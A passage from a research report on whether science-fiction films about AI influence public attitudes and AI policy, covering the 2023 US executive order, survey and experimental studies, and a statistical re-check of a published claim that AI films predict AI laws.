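The best evidence for the film's influence is that some of the companies' promises became compulsory. In July companies volunteered to test their models and publish the results, but by the end of October the largest developers had to report test results to the government. If Biden saw the film in between, it might have made him less willing to rely on promises. However, the White House had already announced that it planned binding rules. Its 21 July text calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the fact sheet mentions the coming order.

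The deadlines look urgent too. Stanford HAI found that 72 per cent of the requirements had a fixed date. Of those, 94 per cent fell within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days. In the safety section, 90 per cent had a date, compared with half in the sections on workers and privacy. These priorities could reflect the influence of a film in which an AI sinks a submarine, but the Stanford researchers suggested two more ordinary explanations: agencies had already started on many of the tasks, and the White House wanted results before Biden's first term ended.

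Britain's AI Safety Summit probably also influenced the timing of the signing. It opened two days later, on 1 November, with Kamala Harris due to attend, and arriving without an American policy would have been awkward for her. The administration was already in a hurry by August, when Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, gave the interview that Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023).

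Officials gave somewhat different accounts of how fast Biden wanted the work done. Zients recalled Biden telling staff to move faster than government normally does, while another official told Landers and Barr that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed. Zients did not say when Biden told staff to move faster, but if it was on the Monday after the screening, the film would deserve some credit for that instruction.

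Other records could show the same thing. Planning documents might reveal that the White House had meant to publish in the winter and moved the date forward soon after the screening. Drafts from before and after that weekend might show that a deadline was shortened or a request became a requirement, ideally with a note from Reed explaining why. Either would be much better evidence than a provision that happens to resemble the plot. The final review on 26 October is unlikely to have produced such a change. Boak and O'Brien report that it ran for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, which suggests that Biden was interested, but almost everything in the order must have been settled by then.

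### The order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty, the part of the order closest to the film, had lasted less than fifteen months. A February 2026 update to *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order* (Werner, 2024) lists the safety reports and the federal hiring programmes among the measures that the new administration had paused, restructured or abolished. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as telling officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

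Federal measures in force in December 2026 include Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which sets up government reviews of the most advanced models before release, and a memorandum of 6 June on testing AI for national security. Developers submit models for these reviews voluntarily, whereas Biden had made reporting compulsory.

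## Surveys and experiments on whether science fiction changes views of AI

A film could affect an order without leaving any trace in its text, by making voters or officials more afraid of AI. Critics of AI regulation have claimed for years that this happens. Social scientists have tested parts of the claim, nearly always on members of the public, and their results are much less clear-cut than the critics suggest.

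### The critics' argument

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that tends to oppose heavy regulation of technology, published *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies* on the eve of the 2016 Oscars. ITIF complained that far-fetched films sometimes affect policy decisions, and warned that fixating on doomsday plots could lead to rules that slow innovation. It also proposed a spoof Oscar for the best "techno-pocalypse", with five nominees from 2015, including *Ex Machina*, whose character Ava it called "the psychotic robot creation of a hermit billionaire tech genius".

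ITIF gave one example of a film reaching a policy maker. At a 2013 Senate hearing about threats from space, a senator cited *Armageddon*, in which astronauts try to blow up an asteroid, and Joan Johnson-Freese of the US Naval War College explained that the film was a poor guide to what the country should do. The example wasn't about AI, and ITIF named no rule that resulted from the exchange. ITIF also mentioned a 2015 survey in which 22 per cent of American adults were afraid of AI, but it had no evidence that films were the reason.

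The policy analyst Adam Thierer described modern science fiction as "dripping with dystopian dread" in *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). The piece reprints an essay he wrote on how such fiction shapes the debate over AI and robotics.

In a Californian law journal, one author argues that films and television have for decades shown computers, robots and androids rebelling and killing people, and draws on social science research to argue that such stories encourage audiences to see AI in a bad light. The author then considers proposals for an industry pause, a legal moratorium and a federal agency to license advanced AI. The author warns that a pause might be hard to lift because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, and that licensing might stifle innovation and make companies less competitive. The author concludes that policy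 makers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before deciding anything.

These objections to pauses and licences, such as the difficulty of lifting a pause, apply whether or not films influenced the people who support them. Using films to discount the supporters' fear requires several things to be true. Fiction has to present AI mostly as a menace, and watching it has to make people more hostile to AI than they would have been. Their hostility has to be exaggerated, since a film that alerted people to a real danger would be helping them. It also has to lead the people who write the rules to make them stricter, either through their own viewing or through pressure from voters.

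No survey can establish whether the fear is exaggerated, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. The claim about what fiction contains is also open to dispute. In *beyond robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter answered a writer who had blamed the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films and *Battlestar Galactica* for objections to armed robots. She replied that American science fiction also has plenty of benign killer robots, which nobody seems to mind. ITIF similarly observed that the robots in *Star Wars* never want to exterminate humanity.

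### Autonomous weapons and the "killer robot" label

The most direct test of the critics' argument concerns autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people.

Carpenter found in a survey that support for the campaign was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The label did seem to affect media coverage, but she concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

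She then ran a fuller experiment with Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts, which they described on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, and which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that Young and Carpenter could test whether thinking about the films changed their answers about the weapons, a technique called priming. They also tested whether attitudes changed when the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

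Across the whole sample, neither the label nor the priming made a significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people were, and the most devoted fans were more opposed still if they had just answered the film questions. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

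Young and Carpenter did not control who watched science fiction, so the fans might oppose the weapons for some other reason, such as reading more about technology. They did control who got the film questions first, so being reminded of the films probably changed the fans' answers. This is still not the evidence the critics need, because a reminder can bring out an attitude that someone already has without showing where it came from.

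The result for everyone else doesn't rule out an effect from films. With about 500 people in each half, a gap of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question usually wouldn't be statistically significant. Nearly every American adult also knows what the Terminator is, so the survey had no comparison group unfamiliar with killer robots. If the films made the whole country slightly more nervous in the 1980s, asking about them thirty years later might well not change people's answers.

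A Hollywood name had not changed public attitudes to autonomous weapons, but other kinds of argument do. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, a result he discussed in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed people the film villains in an experiment within a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

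The experiment varied the pictures separately. Some people saw none, some saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and some saw two real household-style robots. The rest saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the second *Avengers* film. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it, and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral.

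The pictures by themselves made no significant difference. The messages made a small difference, with average support at 2.59 among people who read the hopeful message and 2.41 among those who read the warning. Neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no message. The pictures mattered in combination with the messages. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful message and saw the voice assistants.

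That half-point gap does not isolate the effect of the villains, because the two groups differed in what they read as well as what they saw, and they were the most extreme of sixteen groups of roughly 120 people each. Even the most worried group leaned slightly in favour of AI.

Newspapers make the same pairing when they print a picture of a Terminator above an article about the dangers of AI. On this evidence, the picture may slightly strengthen the article's warning. But a logo is a poor substitute for a story, and Bingaman and colleagues measured only the immediate response to a single brief exposure, whereas people who saw *Dead Reckoning* watched a story about the Entity for more than two and a half hours.

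### Film clips, whole films and imagined scenarios

For *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) exposed people to much more fiction. In the first of three experiments, they randomly assigned 272 adults to three groups. One read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, another did the same with *Divergent*, and the third answered the questions before seeing anything. The other two experiments used about 700 college-age people. Both stories are about young people rebelling against a cruel elite, so they have little to do with AI, although ITIF included the last *Hunger Games* film among its nominees.

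The stories made people more willing to justify violence against an unjust government. Participants rated actions from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). Across the three experiments, the *Hunger Games* groups rated armed rebellion 27 on average, compared with 20 for people who had seen nothing, and violent protest 27, compared with 21. Their ratings of civil disobedience hardly differed, and they trusted politicians no less than the others.

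In the second experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, so on-screen violence alone was not enough to produce one. In the third, Jones and Paris showed one group real news reports and footage of the 2013–2014 protests in Thailand, including tear gas, water cannons and bloody injuries. They wrote on Good Authority that the real events had little effect on attitudes, less than the fictional ones.

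The third experiment is weaker than that summary suggests. The *Hunger Games* group rated armed rebellion and violent protest about five points higher than people who had seen nothing, but neither difference was statistically significant, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction. The pooled results are still good evidence that a short piece of fiction can change a political judgement, at least for the duration of a survey.

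*The Hunger Games* also has an unusually clear lesson, that people should fight back. The effect of *Ex Machina* on opinions about AI policy is harder to predict, because viewers disagree about whether Ava is the villain.

Markus Appel and his co-authors showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and a control group a different film. The first group came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a stronger sense of connection to such robots and, in turn, a more favourable response to them. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. The result presumably depends on the robot, and Ava from *Ex Machina* might not have produced as favourable a response.

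People's existing knowledge seems to matter too. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people worked with an AI system to build personalised imaginary scenarios about policy risks. On satellite cybersecurity, the scenarios shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with a ready-made story and 0.67 compared with a placebo. A shift of 0.54 would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to a point beyond about seven people in ten. On science funding, the shifts were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one was not statistically significant.

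The researchers suggest that people had more settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Ideology also explained more of the differences in attitudes to science funding. If films work similarly, *Her* and *Transcendence* were more likely to change minds in 2014, when few people had thought much about AI, than *Dead Reckoning* was in the summer of 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT.

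A non-fiction event produced a similar pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard, where audience members estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded. Their median estimate was 50 per cent before the event and 70 per cent after it, and estimates rose most among people who knew least about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend, and its initial estimate was already very high.

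### Why science-fiction viewers often favour new technology

Young and Carpenter found that the keenest viewers of films about dangerous machines were the most hostile to autonomous weapons, as we would expect if such films make people hostile to technology. But researchers have linked science-fiction viewing with greater support for many other technologies, including therapeutic cloning, gene editing, robotic space probes and AI itself.

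In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched science fiction more often were more likely to support developing mind uploading, the technology in *Transcendence*. This held even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, income, politics, religion and total film and television viewing. Total viewing itself was not connected with support. The survey also found an indirect connection for terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. Frequent science fiction viewers tended to become more absorbed in the stories, and more absorbed viewers were more supportive of terraforming.

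Interest in science news predicted support for mind uploading more strongly than science fiction did, with coefficients of 0.42 and 0.27 on similar four-step scales. Overall support was modest, averaging 1.72 on a scale where 2 is neutral.

Even a film that makes a technology frightening, as *Transcendence* does with mind uploading, can make it look exciting. David Kirby, the historian who wrote about the "WarGames effect", argues that *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film, contributed to the development of virtual reality, the technology it portrays.

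A simpler explanation is self-selection. People who already like the idea of new technology are more likely to watch films about it, so a survey could show a link even if the films changed no one's mind. The 2024 survey paper acknowledged that the influence could run in either direction, or both. Allowing for age and sex removes some of the problem, but no list of background questions covers everything that might lead someone to like both science fiction and new technology.

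In the *Hunger Games* experiments, participants who already knew the series were about eight points more accepting of violent action than those who didn't, whichever group they were in. Younger people were also more accepting of it. When Jones and Paris adjusted for age and sex, the gap fell to six points, so some of the series' apparent influence was probably due to the age of its fans. The effect of the clips shown in the experiment stayed at seven points after the same adjustment, because random assignment had already made the groups similar.

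Self-selection could also hide an effect that the critics would expect. Suppose technology enthusiasts watch the most science fiction, and each film makes them a little more worried. They might still view technology more favourably than everyone else, and a one-time survey would show only that heavy viewers like technology. The 2024 result is therefore relevant to ITIF's argument but doesn't refute it.

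### What students in Budapest did with the films

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, used long interviews rather than a multiple-choice survey. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected.

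The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. About a third used a film as shorthand that they expected the interviewer to understand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another described people running from the flames in a war against robots, and thought the scene probably came from a film whose title he had forgotten.

The students' good futures were vaguer and more modest, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Only a few students drew on hopeful science fiction. Their examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, which is a somewhat surprising choice because its AI breaks the hero's heart.

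Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They think people lack stories about good futures with AI, and that this could make it harder for the public to discuss what it wants from the technology. This influence is subtler than the one ITIF had in mind, because people can find disaster easy to picture without expecting it.

Most of the students made that distinction. Only two thought that science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it completely unrealistic. The rest usually found some truth in it that film-makers had exaggerated for drama. They tended to put the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the pessimism and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

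The films had nevertheless reached almost everyone. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction before the interviewer did. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. This is a serious problem for any survey that sorts people by what they have watched, because people who avoid such films still pick up the plots from jokes and conversation.

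In the later interviews, students relied more on their own experience with ChatGPT and similar tools and less on films. Some thought the new systems made the films look exaggerated, and others thought the films now looked more plausible. The earlier and later interviews were with different groups of 30 students, so comparing them can't show that any individual's views changed. The sample is also small, young and well educated, and people asked to imagine a terrible future with robots are likely to mention the Terminator.

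The interviews suggest that fiction could bias policy toward doing too little about AI, while critics fear the opposite. People who associate AI disasters with films may assume such disasters are far off, or dismiss a real warning because it sounds like a plot. Hawking and his co-authors were worried about this when they wrote about *Transcendence*. The law-journal author discusses only the risk of doing too much, but a government that did too little for this reason would also be under the distorting influence of science fiction.

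### Campaigners and officials

None of these participants was making policy. The closest work to research inside a policy debate is Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), for which she interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their main events. She complained that scholars of international relations often assert that popular culture affects policy but rarely investigate whether it does.

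Her sources include "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", a post by the campaigner Mary Wareham on the campaign's website from February 2014, the month a remake of *RoboCop* opened. Wareham used the film as a timely occasion to make her case, much as Hawking and his colleagues used *Transcendence* two months later. Human Rights Watch had already published *Losing Humanity*, its case against such weapons, in 2012, so the campaigners had their argument well before this film.

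Campaigners also consider their audience when deciding whether to mention a film. Carpenter's survey suggests that the "killer robot" label helped attract journalists without making the public more opposed to the weapons. The press attention could still matter to a treaty campaign because diplomats are more likely to discuss a subject that is in the news, though it may not affect what their governments decide.

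People who work on the subject sometimes suspect a deeper influence. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" on them, in a passage from his book quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank. He asks whether people would fear such weapons at all if science fiction had not prepared them to. Scharre has heard far more of these conversations than most researchers have, but he can't observe how they would have gone without the films.

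Other researchers have looked at the Cold War. Reynolds (2023) mentions research in which popular culture shaped how policy makers thought about security problems, and gives the example of *Star Wars*, which became associated with Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. That association is weak evidence, because opponents spread the nickname to make the plan sound absurd. Daniel Furman and Paul Musgrave have a stronger case. According to Jones and Paris, they found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped important parts of foreign policy under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Furman and Musgrave argue that fiction can give people "synthetic experiences", which then affect how they think about real events. Their research is about officials, but the thrillers were about submarines and spies rather than AI.

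*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers two waves of a survey, in 2022 and 2023. Its key findings deal with jobs, well-being and regulation, and none concerns what the officials had watched or read. By 2023, 55 per cent of local policy makers had a negative view of AI's effects up to 2100, and 22 per cent had a positive one. They had become more pessimistic and more in favour of regulation since the first wave. The arrival of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. Most also thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

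A future survey of officials could find out a little more at low cost by using Young and Carpenter's method and asking half the officials about films before asking them about AI. A better study would show some officials a film and then ask all of them to amend the same draft rule, because an official's general anxiety about AI may have little effect on how they amend a particular clause. National policy makers would be harder to recruit, and staff, lawyers and lobbyists also influence their decisions.

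Even a large study of officials would measure only an average effect, which can't rule out an effect on one person. Young and Carpenter found a response among devoted fans that disappeared in the sample as a whole. Bruce Reed's account of the Camp David screening concerns a single viewer, the president. The only attempt to connect AI films with AI laws statistically compares counts of each over time, a method that didn't require asking officials what they had seen.

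## A published claim that AI films predict AI laws, checked against its own data

*The Pygmalion effect in AI* (Mateo Sanguino, 2025), a statistical study by an engineer at the University of Huelva in Spain, reported that the number of AI films released in one year helps to predict the number of AI laws in the next. *Artificial Intelligence Review* published it online in October 2025. If correct, the result would be the best quantitative evidence that films influence AI policy, but the reported figures come from the opposite test, of whether laws predict films. The study's data show almost no sign that films predict laws.

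The title refers to a psychological finding that expectations can change results, as when pupils do better because their teachers expect them to. Mateo Sanguino suggests that hopeful stories speed up AI development in a similar way, and that frightening ones, including *Ex Machina*, encourage restrictive laws.

### The counts

He searched the film database IMDb for the keyword "artificial intelligence" and kept 415 films in which AI was central to the story. He took the laws from his own survey of AI policy around the world. The test uses only the last eight years of data.

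| Year | AI films | AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17 | 1 |
| 2018 | 26 | 1 |
| 2019 | 28 | 2 |
| 2020 | 26 | 1 |
| 2021 | 27 | 2 |
| 2022 | 19 | 3 |
| 2023 | 24 | 3 |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 |

*Her*, *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina* came out before 2017, so the test doesn't cover them. *Dead Reckoning* could be one of the 24 films for 2023, but it would count no more than a documentary that few people saw.

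### How a Granger test works

The British economist Clive Granger introduced the test in 1969. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* explains it with national income, which people can partly predict from its recent past. If a second data series improves that prediction, it "Granger-causes" national income.

The word "causes" is misleading here. A falling barometer helps to predict rain but doesn't cause it. EViews' *Granger Causality*, part of the manual for a statistics program, says the term doesn't mean that one thing is the result of the other. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) adds that a third factor can produce a link between two series that have no effect on each other. For example, a surge of public interest in AI might lead to films within a year and laws within two, and the films would then seem to predict the laws.

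### The one-year test, step by step

The calculations from here on are this report's own. They use only the counts in the table, and anyone can repeat them in a spreadsheet.

The first step is to predict the number of laws in each year from the previous year's number alone. The best-fitting straight line is 0.35 plus 1.12 times the previous year's number. The second step is to add the previous year's films and fit again. The data start in 2017, so that year has no prediction and seven years remain.

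| Year | Actual laws | Predicted from past laws | Predicted from past laws and films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1.47 | 1.21 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 2020 | 1 | 2.59 | 2.74 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 2022 | 3 | 2.59 | 2.70 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| 2024 | 5 | 3.71 | 3.73 |

The predictions are nearly the same with and without films. The sum of the squared yearly errors is 5.647 without films and 5.509 with them, about 2 per cent lower. Each extra film goes with about 0.04 more laws the following year, or one more law for every 28 extra films.

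A useless predictor usually improves the fit a little, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. One version divides the improvement by the remaining error and multiplies by the number of years, which gives a chi-squared statistic of 7 × 0.138 / 5.509, or about 0.18. Another version, the F test, adjusts for the small number of years. It multiplies by 4 instead of 7, which is the seven years minus the three numbers fitted for the line that includes films. The result is F = 0.10, with a p-value of about 0.77, meaning that a useless predictor would do at least this well about three times in four.

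Mateo Sanguino reported a chi-squared statistic of 7.6605 for this test, with a p-value of 0.0056.

### Where the reported figures come from

The table of counts produces 7.6605 only when laws are used to predict films. In that direction, the previous year's laws cut the total squared error from 137.198 to 65.508, and 7 × 71.690 / 65.508 is 7.66. The two-year test, which uses the counts from both preceding years, has the same problem.

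| | One year back | Two years back |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared reported for films predicting laws | 7.6605 | 17.0558 |
| Chi-squared recalculated, films predicting laws | 0.18 | 2.58 |
| F test, films predicting laws | F = 0.10, p = 0.77 | F = 0.21, p = 0.84 |
| Chi-squared recalculated, laws predicting films | 7.6605 | 17.0558 |
| F test, laws predicting films | F = 4.38, p = 0.10 | F = 1.42, p = 0.51 |

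Both reported figures match the reverse test to four decimal places, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Mateo Sanguino first rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't affect the statistics.

He probably put the columns in the wrong order. He doesn't name his software, but his labels, "SSR-based F test" and "SSR-based chi2 test", closely match the output of a function in statsmodels, a Python statistics package. According to its documentation, the function tests whether the series in the second column Granger-causes the series in the first. Someone who enters films and then laws, following the order in the claim, will therefore test whether laws predict films. Williams makes this mistake in a 2025 online tutorial, entering series A and then series B and concluding from the output that A causes B.

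Mateo Sanguino also tested whether the number of academic papers on AI predicts the number of films, and the figures he reported match the reverse direction too, with films predicting papers. That supports the explanation, but his figures for papers and laws match neither direction, so there may be another error. Only checking his code could settle the matter. The university's record of his article lists no correction, and nobody appears to have published a reply.

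### Whether laws predict films instead

It would be a mistake to turn the headline round and announce that AI laws affect Hollywood. The reverse result is weak as well.

The two-year test has the least data because it can make predictions only for the six years from 2019 to 2024. It fits a line with five adjustable numbers: a starting level, two for past laws and two for past films. A line with six would normally fit all six years perfectly, whatever the data, and a line with five comes close. The chi-squared version of the test doesn't allow for this, so the close fit counts as evidence that films predict laws. The F test does allow for it, and gives a p-value of 0.51.

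According to the statsmodels documentation, its four versions of the test give similar results. That is roughly true for long series, but here the p-value for laws predicting films one year later is 0.0056 by one version and 0.10 by another. Mateo Sanguino used the chi-squared version for all four results he calls significant, and the F test only for the two he found not to be significant. With the F test, the other two significant results, both for academic papers two years earlier, have p-values of about 0.28 and 0.46, and none of the four is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

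The reverse result also depends heavily on one year. Without 2024, the one-year chi-squared statistic falls from 7.66 to 2.57, and the F test's p-value rises to about 0.34. The count of 15 films for 2024 may be too low, because Mateo Sanguino says he searched IMDb that year and could have missed films released after his search.

The direction of the effect also makes little sense. Each extra law goes with about four fewer films the next year, but an ethics guide in one country seems unlikely to stop studios elsewhere from finishing films they began years earlier.

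A more likely explanation is that the number of films mostly fell after 2019 while the number of laws rose. Granger's original method assumes that a series has no such trend. *Clive Granger*, a British Academy memoir (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013), describes how the statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 what can go wrong when this assumption is false. When he compared pairs of unrelated series that wandered up and down, standard tests found a connection more than 70 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent.

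A common remedy is to use year-to-year changes instead of totals. With one-year lags, changes in films don't significantly predict changes in laws (F = 0.32, p = 0.61), nor do changes in laws predict changes in films (F = 0.15, p = 0.72). There are so few observations that the test could miss a real effect, so the data can't show whether films influence laws.

Granger wanted researchers to test predictions on data they had not used to fit the line, and according to Hendry and Teräsvirta he was disappointed that few did. Mateo Sanguino's table allows one small test of this kind. A line fitted to the years up to 2023 predicts 2.80 laws for 2024 from past laws alone and 2.83 with films included, while the actual number was five.

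### What counted as a law

Mateo Sanguino describes his count as the number of AI regulations enacted, but many of the items in his survey aren't laws. They include China's 2017 development plan, India's national strategy, Japan's principles for human-centred AI, a Canadian bill and a European package of support for start-up companies. He argues that frightening films lead to restrictions. His count treats a plan to spend more on AI the same as a ban, so it would be a poor test of that argument however many years of data it covered.

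It is also unclear how he arrived at the yearly totals. His text describes both an Indian and a European strategy for 2018, for example, but the table lists one law for that year.

The 2023 order appears under the wrong date. Mateo Sanguino describes an American executive order of 2021 with the same aims, but cites remarks Biden and Harris made about the order in 2023. He then mentions a 2024 Biden order that set up the American AI safety institute, which may be the same order again. If he counted the order in 2021, the totals are small enough that moving it to 2023 makes the one-year effect of films on laws almost exactly zero.

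### How far he takes the claim

Mateo Sanguino warns that the test "does not imply true causation" and says readers should treat the results as signs of possible influence. He also acknowledges that economic competition, geopolitics and technical breakthroughs affect policy, and that his methods may not capture how institutions work.

He is less cautious in the rest of the article. He describes the impact of films on laws as "both immediate and sustained over time", and says this is because films shape voters' opinions, which then influence politicians. He has no yearly data on those opinions. His evidence on public opinion is an open online poll by the Spanish news outlet *20 Minutos*, in which 75 per cent of 4,883 respondents said the EU's AI law was necessary. The question he reports was about regulation and didn't mention films.

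The main problem is that the data don't show that films predict laws. His warning is only about causation, so a reader could take it seriously and still believe that they do.

### What a better study would measure

A better study would need many more observations. Monthly counts over the same eight years would give 96 instead of eight, but most months would have no new law, so the researcher would need a method suited to rare events.

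The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, so a film released in 2022 or 2023 can't have prompted the proposal. A test that looks back two years from the final vote would still count those films as influences. It would be better to date each law from its first public draft and record later amendments separately. The researcher should also separate binding rules from strategies and spending plans, and note which danger each rule addresses.

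Films need more careful measurement too. Ticket sales and streaming figures would distinguish *Dead Reckoning* from a film that played at two festivals. Researchers have begun to collect such figures. *The economics of AI in cinema* (Abdelhafiz, Safdar and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI-themed films perform financially. Someone who had not seen the results would then have to sort the films by plot, since a film about a robot that helps an old man commit burglaries is unlikely to inspire the same law as one about the Entity.

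The study would also have to include the obvious rival explanations, such as news coverage of AI, new models and lobbying. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, explains that prediction can't show what causes what without further assumptions. Comparing countries would help. A film would be a more plausible cause if, after its release, legislators proposed more rules about escaped AI in countries where it was a hit than in countries where it was barely shown, especially if news coverage was similar in both groups.

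Even then, the number of laws may be the wrong thing to study, because a film is more likely to affect one clause of a law, or how soon a minister asks for a briefing, than whether a country passes a law.
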